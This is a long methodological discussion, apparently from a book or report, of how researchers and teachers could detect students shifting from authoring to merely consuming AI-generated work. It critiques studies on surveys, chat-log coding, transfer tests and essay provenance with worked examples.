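The journals insist that a human take responsibility, but researchers have no clear equivalent when they write about students. In his study of research abstracts, Poudyal also counted which actors appeared shortly before which kinds of verb. AI appeared before a counted verb 447 times. In 352 cases the verb described an action, such as "generates" or "supports", and in only 29 it described knowing, judging or verifying. Students appeared before a counted verb 354 times, with 222 verbs of action and 84 of knowing, judging or verifying.

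In Poudyal's counts, students appear with verbs of action more than twice as often as with verbs of knowing, judging and verifying combined. This does not support his conclusion that students are more likely to know, judge and verify than to act. Students differ from AI in how often they appear with these three kinds of verb, which make up almost a quarter of the verbs for students and about 6% for AI.

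Verbs of responsibility were rare. Students had three, institutions had one, and AI and teachers had none. Poudyal also collected 166 expressions of obligation or accountability, such as "must" and "accountable for", and recorded who was supposed to do what.

| Who bears the obligation | Expressions |
|---|---|
| Institutions and policy-makers | 37 |
| A policy, curriculum or assessment, standing in for the people behind it | 30 |
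| Teachers | 20 |
| Researchers | 18 |
| Students | 6 |
| AI companies | 2 |
| Nobody in particular | 33 |
| Other, including limits on how people should use AI | 20 |

The phrase "responsible AI" or a close variant occurs 83 times in these abstracts, while "student responsibility" never occurs. Poudyal coded the abstracts alone, using rules that check only a few words ahead and can miss a "not". The full papers may also say more about students' responsibilities than their abstracts do. Still, the abstracts rarely state what students are responsible for, which is striking given how much this literature focuses on academic integrity.

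Poudyal thinks that a genuine assignment of responsibility specifies who is responsible for which claim or decision, what they must do and to what standard, to whom they owe an explanation, and what happens if they fail. "AI outputs should be verified" leaves most of this open. He would prefer a rule that students must check their factual claims and citations against specified kinds of source before submitting. Ben could tell whether he had complied with such a rule, and Chloe would have known before handing in her essay that she had not complied.

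## What would count as a shift from author to consumer

Chloe's teacher may suspect that she has stopped thinking for herself. One essay can't confirm this, because it doesn't show how she thought before. She may always have accepted the first plausible argument she came across, whether it came from a newspaper or, later, a chatbot.

A learner shifts from author to consumer when she generates, validates or owns less of what she claims than she used to on the same kind of work. A difference between two students, such as Ana and Dan, is not a shift, and neither is a change in the student body. Rismanchian and colleagues found that study time on mathematics word problems fell 31.3% in high school and 9.0% in middle school, with no detectable change in Grade 5. This fits the idea that older students have freer access to AI. But different students took college algebra in 2019 and 2025. The averages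 could have moved without any individual changing, if students who had always worked with AI replaced students who never had.

One of the three parts of the definition can also increase while another decreases. Suppose Ana starts taking her arguments from AI, as Ben does, and also starts checking her facts, which she never did before. She now generates less and validates more. A single score for "agency" might not change, so reporting the parts separately is better.

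A shift from author to consumer isn't always a loss. A student who has solved a hundred quadratic equations by hand and now leaves them to software has become more of a consumer of solutions, but few teachers would mind if she can still solve one when she needs to.

### One act, a pattern and a lasting change

*Thinking Less, Trusting More* (Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a student who uses AI to get past a single difficult problem with one who uses it routinely and becomes generally unwilling to reflect, seek understanding or think critically in her courses. Many of the cases that worry teachers fall between these two, so it helps to distinguish three levels.

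| Level | What it means | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| A single act of delegation | She handed over the thinking on this task | A record of how she did the task |
| A pattern over a course | She authors less of her work late in the course than she did early on | A baseline from several early tasks, and comparable tasks later |
| A lasting change of disposition | She has become less inclined to do the thinking, in other courses too and after this one ends | A baseline, comparable tasks and a later follow-up that includes a test without AI |

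Dan's failure to read his essay is a single act. His chat log or a confession would establish it, but neither would show whether he always works this way or was ill that week.

A teacher needs to see more tasks than she might expect before she can establish a pattern. Suppose a student has a constant 80% chance of authoring each essay, independent of the others. In a term with five essays, she has a 33% chance of authoring all five and a 26% chance of authoring three or fewer. A teacher who compared a term with five authored essays to a later term with three would see a decline, even though the difference was due to chance.

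A disposition is harder to establish because it concerns what someone tends to do when she could do otherwise. A supervised test without AI shows what a student can do, but not what she is inclined to do, because she has no choice about using AI. So a researcher also needs to observe students when AI is available but optional. The two methods can give different results, since a student may still be able to build an argument but no longer bother, or may want to think for herself but be out of practice.

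Good baselines are also getting scarce. If 94% of British undergraduates have already used AI for assessed work, a test in the first week of university doesn't measure what they were like before AI, and it will miss the shift in students who became consumers at school.

### Why raw measures mislead

How much a student uses AI is the easiest thing to measure, but it is a poor indicator of who is in charge. Umar (2026), in *Rethinking Giftedness in the Age of Generative AI*, points out that a student can write many prompts and edit the output heavily, yet still leave AI to frame the problem, weigh the evidence and draw the conclusions. Conversely, Ana might have sent a dozen messages about commas without giving up any part of her argument.

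A chat full of objections and replies may contain little of the student's own criticism. In *AI Changes the Learner. But Do We Know How?* (Illingworth and Austin, 2026), an exchange between two educators, Tina Austin warns that students who ask AI to argue against itself can remain spectators if the system supplies the answer, the objection and the rebuttal.

Students in different subjects are also hard to compare, because the subjects ask for different kinds of work. *Disciplinary Differences in Students' Epistemic Agency in Learning with AI*, based on interviews with Korean and Vietnamese students, describes four ways of dealing with knowledge (procedural, discursive, speculative and contextual) that shape how students exercise agency with AI. An engineering student who lets AI write the prose of a lab report has probably handed over less of what her course is meant to teach than a literature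 student who does the same with an essay. In a spring 2026 survey by Henricksen and Gallagher, 84% of undergraduates reported using AI at least weekly, and the frequency varied with discipline. A student who changes her major might therefore report using AI more or less often without any change in how far she is the author of her work.

Even within one course, a change in the mix of tasks can look like a shift from author to consumer. Suppose a student authors 80% of her open tasks, such as essays, and 20% of her routine ones, such as standard exercises. If she keeps to these rates all year but the course moves from mostly open tasks to mostly routine ones, her overall share of authored work falls.

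| | Open tasks authored | Routine tasks authored | All tasks authored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the course | 12 of 15 | 1 of 5 | 13 of 20 |
| Late in the course | 4 of 5 | 3 of 15 | 7 of 20 |

Her share of authored work falls from 65% to 35%, although she has not changed. The remedy is to compare open tasks with open tasks and routine tasks with routine tasks, or to calculate her share for a fixed mix of the two. With ten tasks of each kind, she would author 10 of 20 in both periods.

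A change in the mix of tasks can also hide a real shift. Suppose the course runs the other way, from 5 open and 15 routine tasks to 15 open and 5 routine ones. Another student authors 80% of the open tasks early on but 60% later, and 20% of the routine tasks throughout. Her total rises from 7 tasks out of 20 to 10 out of 20, even though she is giving up a larger share of the open tasks, which are the work that matters.

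### Asking students about their agency

Questionnaires are the cheapest instrument. One, the Student Learning Agency Scale in Generative Artificial Intelligence-Supported Contexts, has 34 items and three dimensions, which Wang and colleagues describe in their review of 123 studies. *Key abilities* include self-regulation and self-reflection. *Active actions* cover taking part, being selective and acting responsibly. *Essential mental characteristics* include motivation, persistence and self-efficacy (confidence in one's ability to do something).

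Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GenAI literacy and GenAI-assisted self-regulated learning behaviors*, gave the scale to 434 students of special education in China. Students who scored higher on agency also reported regulating their learning more when they used AI. The items had a high reliability coefficient, 0.94 out of 1, which means that students answered similar items in similar ways but not that their answers were accurate. The same students rated both their agency and their behaviour, so a student who overrated herself would have scored high on both.

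Including self-efficacy in a measure of agency makes a shift especially hard to detect. Wang and colleagues discuss studies in which students who used AI more often became more confident and more dependent on it. Such a student could score higher on agency while doing less of the thinking.

There is also some direct evidence that students describe their use of AI inaccurately. Abdelghani, Kaiser and Murayama (2026), in *Changes in Help-Seeking Strategies Predict unaided Performance during AI-based Mathematical Learning*, found that the kind of help Grade 9 students said they intended to seek only weakly matched the help they then asked for.

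### Coding what students do

Process traces such as chat logs avoid this problem, but someone has to interpret them. Many researchers use ICAP, Michelene Chi and Ruth Wylie's scheme for sorting what learners visibly do into passive, active, constructive and interactive modes. *Exploring the Design and Impact of Interactive Worked Examples for Learners* (2026) gives classroom examples of each mode and states the theory's main prediction, that students learn more as they move from passive to interactive. In *From Dialogue to Task* (2026), Zhuang, Bakharia and colleagues adapted the modes to conversations with AI.

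| Mode | In ordinary study | In a conversation with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | Reading a text or watching a video | Asking for the correct answer |
| Active | Copying out solution steps | Asking what a particular term means in this problem |
| Constructive | Comparing two cases, or posing a question of one's own | Reasoning that a higher price will lead suppliers to offer more |
| Interactive | Explaining ideas to one another in a discussion | Challenging AI's answer because it conflicts with a result that works |

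The ICAP modes are fairly coarse, since a brief reply to someone's idea and a long exchange that refines it can both count as interactive. *Measuring Cognitive Engagement in Collaborative Discourse with an Extended ICAP Framework* (2026) therefore spreads the modes over a seven-point scale.

Zhuang and colleagues collected conversations from 1,681 students in 40 university courses. The students used a platform where they write practice questions, review one another's questions and answer them, with a different AI assistant for each activity. The platform also has buttons that send ready-made requests. In 1,894 of the 2,723 conversations, students sent only these requests, so a simple count of conversations would mostly reflect button presses.

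Of the remaining 829 conversations, 37% were passive, 27% active, 14% constructive and 13% interactive, and the rest were off-task. GPT-5.5 did most of the coding, after the researchers had compared its codes with those of two human coders on a sample of 200. It agreed with them reasonably well, though less well than they agreed with each other. The hardest distinction was between generic requests and those with specific content.

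Zhuang and colleagues also found the task-mix problem in practice. About 41% of conversations were constructive or interactive when students were writing questions, but only 10% were when students were answering them. A student who matched the average in both activities would seem to become much more passive if her course moved from writing questions to answering them. Zhuang and colleagues warn that a mostly passive record may reflect the task and the assistant rather than the student's general capacity.

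Among questions by students who had typed at least one message themselves, those from conversations labelled constructive or interactive got an average peer rating of 4.33 out of 5, compared with 4.08 for the others, after adjustment for factors such as the students' earlier ratings. How often students switched between the chat and their draft had no clear relation to the rating. But these are ratings of work done with AI, so they don't show what the students could have done alone.

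ICAP also measures engagement in the conversation, not authorship. If Ana worked out her whole argument on paper and then typed "make this sound better", her conversation would count as passive. But a student who follows the AI's suggestions through six rounds of revision might count as interactive, because the researchers list applying suggestions as a sign of that mode. Catching this requires coding what a student does with an answer as well as what she asks for. RelianceScope, a framework for problem-solving chats, codes both.

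Who supplies the logs matters as well. *AI in the Wild* (2026) analyses 2,078 chat logs that 821 students at the Technion, an Israeli university, submitted voluntarily for a little course credit. Dan might not have volunteered his logs. Schnatz and Bieri closely examined the prompting journal and final text of just one group of engineering students in Zurich. They found signs of decision-making and evaluation, but students may present themselves at their best in a journal they write for a course.

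The main advantage of traces here is that they can reveal change over time. Abdelghani and colleagues gave 112 Grade 9 students an AI tutor for a session of mathematical modelling. The students took tests without AI before and after the session. Once the researchers knew a student's first score, overall summaries of how she had used the tutor did not help predict her final score, but the direction in which her use changed did. Students whose requests turned towards understanding, and away from getting or confirming answers, did better on the final test. These changes happened within one session, so they are not evidence of lasting habits, but they suggest that averaging a student's behaviour can hide informative changes.

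### Asking for a defence, and taking AI away

An oral defence, in which the student explains her work and answers questions about it, is the most direct test of answerability. Umar also expects a student who owns her work to be able to separate her contribution from AI's. This is a demanding standard, because people who write with an inline assistant often can't tell where their ideas came from.

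An oral defence is a poor test of who generated the argument, since Ben would do better in one than Ana. It is more useful for testing whether a student validated the argument, because a teacher can ask Ben how he checked a claim and what would have made him drop it.

A transfer test gives the student a new problem that calls for the same ideas, normally without AI. Umar distinguishes what a student achieves with AI (*supported performance*) from what she achieves without it (*independent competence*) and what she can do with the idea in another context (*transfer*). A high mark for an AI-assisted essay is evidence only of supported performance. A transfer test shows whether a student can generate an argument, but it doesn't show whether she generated the one she handed in last month. It can also test validation if the teacher plants a false claim and checks whether students notice it.

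| Instrument | Generating | Validating | Owning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency questionnaire | Only her opinion of it | Only her opinion of it | Felt ownership, if it asks |
| Coded process trace | Yes, if the thinking appears in the record | Yes, if the checking does | Very little |
| Oral defence | Poorly | In part | Answerability |
| Transfer test | Whether she can | Whether she can, if it includes flawed claims | In part, since she has to use the idea herself |

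None of these instruments can detect a shift unless it is used at least twice, because a student who fails a transfer test in May may also have failed it in September.

### What a single survey can show

Choudhuri and colleagues surveyed 299 STEM students at five North American universities between April and June 2025. The students rated their trust in AI, how routinely they used it and three habits of mind: reflection, the need to understand and critical thinking. Those who used AI more reported less of all three. A student one standard deviation above average in AI use scored about 0.66 standard deviations lower on reflection, 0.41 lower on critical thinking and 0.21 lower on the need to understand. Students who trusted AI more also used it more.

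The researchers had not expected to find that students who enjoyed technology, tolerated risk and felt confident with computers used AI more, and that this greater use was associated with weaker self-reported habits of thought. Neither seniority nor experience with AI significantly changed these relationships.

Choudhuri and colleagues suggest that students may be caught in a "cognitive debt cycle", in which relying on AI weakens the habits they would need to rely on it less. This is possible, but if students who already disliked reflecting took up AI most eagerly, heavy users would reflect less than light users, as in the survey, even if AI had changed nobody's habits. A third factor, such as a long commute or a part-time job, could also produce the pattern by leaving some students with less time to think and more reason to use AI.

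The statistical model doesn't settle this, because the researchers chose the direction of its arrows, from trust to use to habits. They acknowledge that a survey of this kind shows associations, not causes, and they call for studies that follow students over time. A few of the confidence intervals don't contain their own estimates, so the exact sizes also deserve some caution. The survey gives good reason to look for a shift among heavy users, but it can't show that one took place, since nobody measured these students before they became heavy users.

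Much of the wider literature has the same limitation. Of the 123 studies that Wang and colleagues reviewed, 118 contributed evidence or ideas about how AI supports learners' agency and 108 about how it erodes agency, so at least 103 did both. Counting papers for and against therefore can't settle whether AI supports or erodes agency. The review includes 33 experiments or quasi-experiments, but many of the studies rely on what students said about themselves on one occasion. Wang and colleagues did not grade the studies for quality, and they conclude that research still needs to test how agency and dependence develop over time. They also left out working papers and most research on schools, which include some of the longest studies.

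### Whether anyone has shown a lasting change

In July 2026, Sam Illingworth, who writes the newsletter Slow AI, argued that AI changes the people who use it as well as their work. He drew on interviews with 22 professionals in healthcare and the military. Austin, a researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, replied that the interviews suggest how such a change might happen but include no control group or measurements over time. When the two published their exchange in September, they wrote that no study had yet shown that AI has a lasting effect on a learner's judgement. Austin is working on studies that follow students for longer but has not yet published the results.

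The best candidate for a counterexample comes from *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026), which uses up to 30 months of records on 26,811 secondary school students in one Chinese county. It compares the change in each AI user's results since the month before she started with the change over the same period among students who never used AI. Six months after starting, AI users' homework scores had risen by 18% of the average, and their time per assignment had fallen from 64 to 45 minutes. Their scores in monthly closed-book exams had dropped by 20%. Losses in the high school and college entrance exams took about two years to reach their full size, 24% and 18% respectively.

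This study has a baseline, comparable tasks and a test without AI, and almost no other study has all three. The losses were concentrated among the 81% of users who finished their homework implausibly fast and still got good marks. Users who spent as long on homework as non-users lost little.

There are some reasons to doubt this result. Students reported in June 2025 when they had first used AI, in some cases years earlier, so they may have misremembered, although their teachers had told them to look up their registration date. The method also assumes that users' results would have changed by as much as non-users' if they had never used AI. But a student who loses interest in school may, for that reason, both do worse in exams and start using AI to do his homework. The drop is also very large, at 1.4 standard deviations of students' average scores, or about half that when measured in the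 more usual way, against the spread of scores in a single subject.

Even if the figures are right, they measure what students knew in exams. A student who skipped two years of practice will know less geography, but she may be as willing as ever to question a bad argument, and she might go back to doing her own homework if her marks started to matter to her. Strömberg and colleagues also found that the loss after five months of use shrank from about 25% in early 2023 to about 16% by mid-2025. That suggests students or their teachers were adapting, which is hard to reconcile with a steady decline.

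By contrast, *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found that access to AI improved students' later unaided work. In the experiment, 211 American undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. A random half of the sessions allowed AI. Students in those sessions scored 6.7 percentage points higher on a test they then took without it, and 5.1 points higher a week later. Their unaided essays in the second week were also clearer and more relevant to the question.

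How the students used AI seems to have made a difference. Contractor and Reyes classified 49% of AI users as "augmentation" users, who mostly asked for explanations, and 32% as "automation" users, who had AI do the writing. The augmentation users kept their gains in the test, while the automation users' essays lost their advantage once AI was gone. But students chose how to use AI, so the two groups may have differed from the start. A week is also too short to reveal a disposition, and allowing AI for one session is very different from using it for every assignment.

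Experiments by Liu and colleagues come closer to measuring disposition, because they recorded whether people kept trying. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, people who had worked with AI solved fewer problems and skipped more once it was taken away than people who had worked without it. Slow AI reports that this happened to people who had asked AI for solutions but not to those who had asked for hints. Giving up sooner is the kind of change teachers fear, but the researchers measured it right after people lost help they had got used to, so the effect might be gone by the next day.

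So Austin's objection still stands for judgement. There is fairly strong evidence that outsourcing homework lowers later exam results, and some evidence that getting answers from AI makes people less persistent for a short time. Nobody has shown that AI caused a lasting change in a student who used to test claims and then stopped.

To show such a shift in Chloe, a researcher could give her a set of short arguments every term, some with a hidden flaw. The researcher would first try the sets on other students to make sure they were equally hard. Chloe would work under supervision without AI in some sessions and be free to use it in others. If she caught fewer flaws each year even under supervision, she would be losing the ability to test an argument. If she did as well as ever under supervision but stopped looking for flaws whenever AI was available, her disposition would have changed. The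 sessions would have to continue after the course ended. Students who rarely used AI would have to take the tests too, because boredom with them could also explain a decline. Ideally the researcher would decide at random who used AI, but few students would agree to give it up for two years.

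## Signs of the shift in writing

Many teachers could look at how Chloe writes an essay, though few could test her every term for two years. Writing can change what the writer thinks, so a student who lets AI write for her may also give up some of the thinking. How much she gives up depends on which steps of the writing she leaves to AI.

### Telling and transforming

Bereiter and Scardamalia, who developed knowledge building, also distinguished two ways of composing a text. In one, *knowledge-telling*, the writer takes a cue from the topic and the type of text, recalls something that fits and writes it down. McCutchen's *From Novice to Expert* gives the example of a child writing about swimming, who said "My mom makes me swim back and forth ten times" and wrote nearly the same words. The sentences in the child's text are all about swimming, but the child didn't reconsider any of them in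 light of another.

In *knowledge-transforming*, the writer works at once on content problems (what is true and whether the writer's beliefs are consistent) and rhetorical problems (what the text has to do for its readers). Solving a problem of one kind often creates a problem of the other.

Suppose Ana writes that shops would not lose trade and then imagines a shopkeeper reading it. He would object that his customers drive in from the villages. Persuading him is a rhetorical problem, but Ana can solve it only by asking how many customers come by car and whether they would take a bus. She might end up arguing for a ban combined with a car park at the edge of town. She didn't hold that view when she began, so writing changed what she thought. The new view could still be false, but she has tested it against an objection that her old one ignored.

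In *The Work of Writing*, Galbraith and Baaijen (2018) argue that effective writing also needs a less deliberate process, in which writers form some of their content as they go, guided by an understanding they have never spelled out. This conflicts with deliberate transforming, which requires an explicit organisation that suits the writer's goals. If they are right, a student who asks AI for an outline before writing anything may miss the chance to find out how she understands the subject, even if she writes every sentence herself, because the outline has already organised it for her.

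AI can take over steps in both telling and transforming. It can recall information for a student, which lets her "tell" knowledge she never had. It can also think of objections, reorganise an argument and adapt it to a reader. When it returns a finished paragraph, it has already adapted the content to the reader, so the student never faces the difficulty that sent Ana back to her facts. But Ana could also ask a chatbot to reply as a sceptical shopkeeper would, which would present her with the difficulty and leave her to resolve it.

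### Looking for transformation in finished essays

In *AI in the Writing Process*, Siddiqui, Feliciano and colleagues (2025) tested whether the design of an AI tool affects how much students transform what they read. They randomly assigned 90 undergraduates in the United States to a plain editor, an editor with a chatbot, or Script&Shift, a tool that members of the team had built. Script&Shift lets writers arrange a text in movable layers and use separate AI assistants for brainstorming, detail or feedback. The students wrote 800 to 1,000 words about advertising from a set of sources.

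Two raters coded the essays, counting paraphrasing or copying a source as telling, and analysing, evaluating, applying, elaborating or combining sources as transforming. Essays written with Script&Shift contained significantly more analysis than those written with the plain editor or the chatbot, and more evaluation than those written with the chatbot. The other three kinds of transforming didn't differ significantly between groups. The essays didn't clearly differ in quality either. The average mark was 5.3 with Script&Shift, 5.0 with the plain editor and 4.5 with the chatbot, but marks varied widely within each group.

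Students' sense of control differed much more. On a seven-point scale, they rated their control over the writing at 3.3 with the chatbot, 5.8 with the plain editor and 6.6 with Script&Shift. Surprisingly, students felt more in control with Script&Shift, which uses AI, than with no AI. Siddiqui and colleagues suggest that the unaided writers may have understood "control" differently. The chatbot group agreed strongly (6.1 out of 7) that AI had not replaced their writing, which is hard to reconcile with their low rating for control.

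The raters saw only the finished essays, and a chatbot can evaluate a source as easily as summarise one. Among students using Script&Shift, those who used the AI features more also had more signs of transforming in their essays (a correlation of 0.61). Siddiqui and colleagues treat this as some support for their design, but the same correlation would appear if AI had written part of the analysis. The experiment therefore shows that the tools led to somewhat different essays and very different feelings about them, but not that the chatbot group authored less. Without a later test, it also can't show whether anyone learned less.

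In *Epistemic Agency and Academic Writing in the Age of genAI*, Schnatz (2026) proposes that teachers examine the writing process as well as the text, because the text alone is no longer reliable evidence of a writer's agency. Students could keep a journal of which AI suggestions they adopted, changed or rejected and why, and defend some of those decisions aloud. She does not test how well this works.

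### Who set the thesis

The start of a chat log often shows whether the student had a position before AI offered one. Dan's log would open with the teacher's question, pasted in whole, while Ana's would open with a draft. When a question has only two possible answers, the choice of answer reveals little, so a teacher should look for both the thesis and the main reason for it.

A student may also change her thesis for good reasons. If she starts out against the ban and an objection from AI persuades her to support it, her final position will first appear in the log in AI's words. But the log will also contain her original view, and perhaps her attempts to defend it, unlike the log of a student who adopted AI's thesis at the start.

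A student who picks the best of three theses from a chatbot makes a real decision, but she exercises less agency than if she had come up with the thesis herself, and she may never have considered a fourth. Schnatz points out that AI shapes the options a student chooses from, and holds that the student's responsibility includes noticing which options are missing.

An AI system can also direct the writing by asking questions. *The Agency Gap in AI-Supported Writing* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses "agency gap" to mean a mismatch between the initiative an AI system requires and what a learner can take. A system that depends on good questions may leave a beginner stuck, while one that directs every step leaves a capable student little to decide.

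To study this, they randomly assigned 79 medical and nursing students and recent graduates to one of two AI agents. The *reactive* agent only answered messages. The *proactive* agent led participants through a fixed series of questions and commented on their answers. Participants wrote about 150 words interpreting charts of how nurses had worked on a simulated ward, then did a similar task without AI.

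Conversations with the proactive agent more often connected observations with concepts and with the participants' own inferences, while those with the reactive agent stayed closer to facts and procedure. One participant said that the proactive agent "asked the right questions on what to focus on". Deciding what to focus on is part of framing an argument, and here the agent did it, though this may be good teaching. The researchers also coded the quality of reasoning in the agents' messages, which made up 310 of the 554 in the study, so some of the richer reasoning may have come from the agent.

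When participants wrote without AI, the two groups' scores did not differ significantly. Participants who knew more about generative AI did slightly better, with the odds of a higher overall score rising by 11% for each standard deviation of extra knowledge. This advantage did not differ significantly between the two agents, so the experiment doesn't confirm that proactive guidance makes up for knowing less about generative AI. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure agency directly. They also had no group that did the first task without AI. Their results show that participants behaved differently during the conversation, but don't show that they had less authorship or learned less.

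### Where claims and evidence first appear

A more thorough check is to find where each claim in the finished essay first appeared, which might be in the student's notes, a message she sent or a reply from AI.

Suppose Eva and Farid each write a 1,000-word essay on whether the town library should stop fining people for late books. Each essay makes 12 claims.

Eva starts with a page of notes. Her thesis is that the library should drop the fines, and her main reason is that fines keep poorer families away. The notes also contain seven other claims. She asks a chatbot for more arguments and gets five. She keeps three and rejects two, one because it assumes the library can afford to replace every lost book. Then she has the chatbot turn everything into prose, and she rewrites some of it. The chatbot wrote 700 of the words in the final version.

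Farid pastes the question into a chatbot and gets a thesis and eight supporting claims. He keeps them all and writes most of them up in his own words. He adds three claims based on his own visits to the library and, where he gets stuck, pastes in a total of 300 words from the chatbot.

| | Eva | Farid |
|---|---|---|
| Words from AI | 700 of 1,000 (70%) | 300 of 1,000 (30%) |
| Claims the student originated | 9 of 12 (75%) | 3 of 12 (25%) |
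| First appearance of the thesis | Her notes | AI's first reply |
| AI's claims that the student rejected | 2 of 5 | 0 of 9 |

The share of words a student wrote doesn't show how much of the argument is theirs, because AI can expand a one-line note into a paragraph, and a student can reword a paragraph without changing its claims. Farid wrote most of his essay but took most of its claims from AI, while Eva came up with most of her argument even though she wrote only 30% of the words. If she paraphrased all of AI's prose, her share of the words would rise to 100% without her adding any new ideas.

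AI-text detectors have the same limitation. They estimate whether AI produced the wording of a passage, so even a perfect detector would flag most of Eva's essay and clear most of Farid's. The source of the wording matters in a language class, but it is weak evidence of who thought of the argument.

Counting claims is better, but it can mislead too, because some claims matter more than others. Suppose three of Eva's 12 claims are central to the argument and her teacher counts each of them three times, for a total of 18 points. If the three central claims are Eva's own, she originated 15 of the 18 points, or 83%. If they are the three she took from AI, she originated 9, or 50%. The teacher has to decide which claims are central, and another teacher might decide differently.

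A claim and its evidence can have different origins, so they are worth tracing separately. Eva may have thought of the point about poorer families herself and then asked AI for a figure to support it. The claim would still be hers, but its support would depend on a source she looked for only after making up her mind.

A log also can't show what happened outside it. Eva might have copied her notes from a newspaper or from another chatbot on her phone. An inline assistant could also have influenced claims that she typed herself, as in the experiments with biased assistants. And without a baseline from earlier essays, the log can't show whether she has changed.

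### Revising the substance or only the wording

A student who uses AI text in an essay can still make it more her own by changing what it claims. The size of an edit is a poor measure of this, because replacing "will" with "might" weakens a claim, while replacing every adjective may not change it in any important way.

Zhu, Wang and Searsmith (2025), in *Writing With Machines and Peers*, followed ten graduate students through an eight-week course in which each wrote a 3,500-word review paper. An AI reviewer scored their first drafts against a rubric, suggested improvements and answered questions. After revising, the students got comments from classmates and revised again. The researchers measured how similar successive drafts were by comparing their pairs of adjacent words. A score of 1 meant that two drafts contained the same pairs.

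Two students, whom the researchers call Ethan and Morgan, both sent the AI reviewer many messages, 17 from Ethan and 14 from Morgan. The researchers rated Ethan's engagement as deep on all four of their dimensions and Morgan's as shallow on all four. Ethan asked, for example, whether a paragraph about his own experience would harm his academic tone. In many later messages, Morgan asked for simpler explanations or for "one thing" to fix to get a better score.

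Their drafts complicate this contrast. Ethan's first two drafts had a similarity of 0.90, and he told the AI reviewer that he had added one of its sample paragraphs because it "directly fits into my research". Morgan's first submission and the draft she gave her classmates had a similarity of 0.59. She added new sections, including one on her professional experience, and the researchers describe her writing a new paragraph in her own words instead of using the AI's. The AI reviewer told her what was missing, but she supplied at least some of that content herself. Morgan, who had the shallower conversation, may therefore have generated more of the new material. Coding only the conversation, as with ICAP, would miss this.

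Similarity scores can mislead as well. Another student, Alex, barely changed his paper after the AI review because he had run out of time. Emma mostly corrected grammar, explaining that the AI reviewer had given her full marks for everything except communication. Her light editing reflected the AI's judgment of the substance rather than her own.

Zhu and colleagues show that students use the same AI reviewer in very different ways. Their study had ten students, no comparison group and no later test, so it can't show that the reviewer made anyone less of an author or caused anyone to learn less.

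*Beware of Metacognitive Laziness* (Fan, Tang and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with comparison groups. First, 117 university students spent two hours reading about AI and teaching methods and writing an essay on education in 2035. All wrote in English, their second language, and none had AI at this stage. They then had an hour to revise. During that hour, 35 could use ChatGPT, 25 could chat with an expert on academic writing, 27 had automated tools that checked their writing, and 30 had no extra help.

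The ChatGPT group's essays improved by about two points more than those of any other group, including the one with the human expert. But the groups did not differ significantly on a test about AI in education, or on a test of whether they could apply what they had learned to AI in healthcare.

The researchers also recorded clicks, keystrokes and page views. Students with ChatGPT tended to go back and forth between the chatbot and their essay, while unaided students more often moved between the essay, the readings and the instructions. Fan and colleagues see this as a possible sign of "metacognitive laziness", meaning that students depend on AI and leave some of the planning, monitoring and evaluating to it. They had set ChatGPT up to give advice rather than write the essay, but noticed some students pasting in its example sentences to satisfy the marking criteria.

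The term "laziness" overstates the findings. Students with ChatGPT looked at the instructions and marking criteria more often than unaided students did, and they planned and monitored their work about as often. The groups differed in the order in which they did things, which could also reflect a sensible way of using an adviser. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that they had no established measure of metacognitive laziness.

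The experiment did not find less learning either, since the groups' test results were similar. Everyone had done the main reading before ChatGPT became available, so the tool had little chance to affect those results. The ChatGPT group performed better and behaved differently. The students who pasted in sentences presumably wrote less of their final drafts themselves, but the researchers did not report how much text these students pasted.

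Yan, Greiff and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI* that research on AI in education often confuses performance with learning. They criticise a meta-analysis of 69 studies that set out to measure AI's effect on "student learning" but reported an improvement of about 0.7 standard deviations in academic performance. They also cite a study in which AI helped undergraduates give better feedback to their peers, but the improvement shrank once the help stopped.

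Yan and colleagues are less careful in their claim about laziness. They cite the experiment by Fan and colleagues as an indication that *frequent* use of AI for essays can foster laziness, although the students in that experiment used ChatGPT for at most an hour.

### Whether the student ever rejects a suggestion

When a student turns down a suggestion and can say why, she has compared it with something of her own, such as a fact, an aim or a standard. Eva did this when she rejected the argument that relied on replacing every lost book. Farid accepted all nine claims he got, which might mean he wasn't evaluating them.

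A student might accept every AI suggestion because the suggestions were good. Suppose 95% of an AI system's suggestions deserve acceptance, and each one is good or bad independently of the others. A student with perfect judgment would then have a 36% chance of accepting all of the next 20, but only about a 5% chance of accepting all of the next 60. An unbroken run of acceptances over a whole course is therefore much stronger evidence that the student isn't judging the suggestions than an unbroken run in a single essay.

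Rejecting a suggestion can be a way of avoiding work. Ethan was writing about AI in language learning, and the AI reviewer advised him to discuss competing theories. He refused, saying that none of the theories in his field took a negative view of AI and that adding more would turn his paper into a "theory heaven". When a classmate later recommended Flow Theory, which Ethan himself had mentioned to the AI reviewer, he called it a good idea but still left it out.

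Zhu and colleagues think that Ethan tended to hold back when a suggestion demanded a lot of thought or challenged his approach. They may be right, but he still took a position on what his paper should contain and gave reasons that a reader could dispute, so the decision was his even if it was a poor one.

Morgan also didn't use some of the AI reviewer's advice about theory, but she gave no reason. When a classmate named the missing theories in the margin, she added them, so she may have found the AI's advice too vague to act on. A tally of accepted and unused suggestions would not distinguish her response from Ethan's refusal. The journal that Schnatz recommends could, because students have to give their reasons in it.

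### Whether the writer can restate and defend the text

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known study of what students retain from essays they wrote with AI. The researchers divided 54 participants into three groups of 18, who wrote with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tools. Each participant wrote one essay in each of three sessions while electrodes on their head recorded brain activity. According to Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?*, they had 20 minutes per essay and answered questions such as whether we should always think before we speak.

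The ChatGPT group reported the least ownership of their essays and had trouble quoting from them accurately. The blog post *Your Brain on AI* reports that 83% could not recall a single sentence, which in a group of 18 would be 15 people. The ChatGPT group also had the weakest connectivity, a measure of how strongly activity in different parts of the brain is linked. In a fourth session, 18 participants switched between ChatGPT and no tools. Those who gave up ChatGPT showed more connectivity than before, but less than people who had worked without tools from the start.

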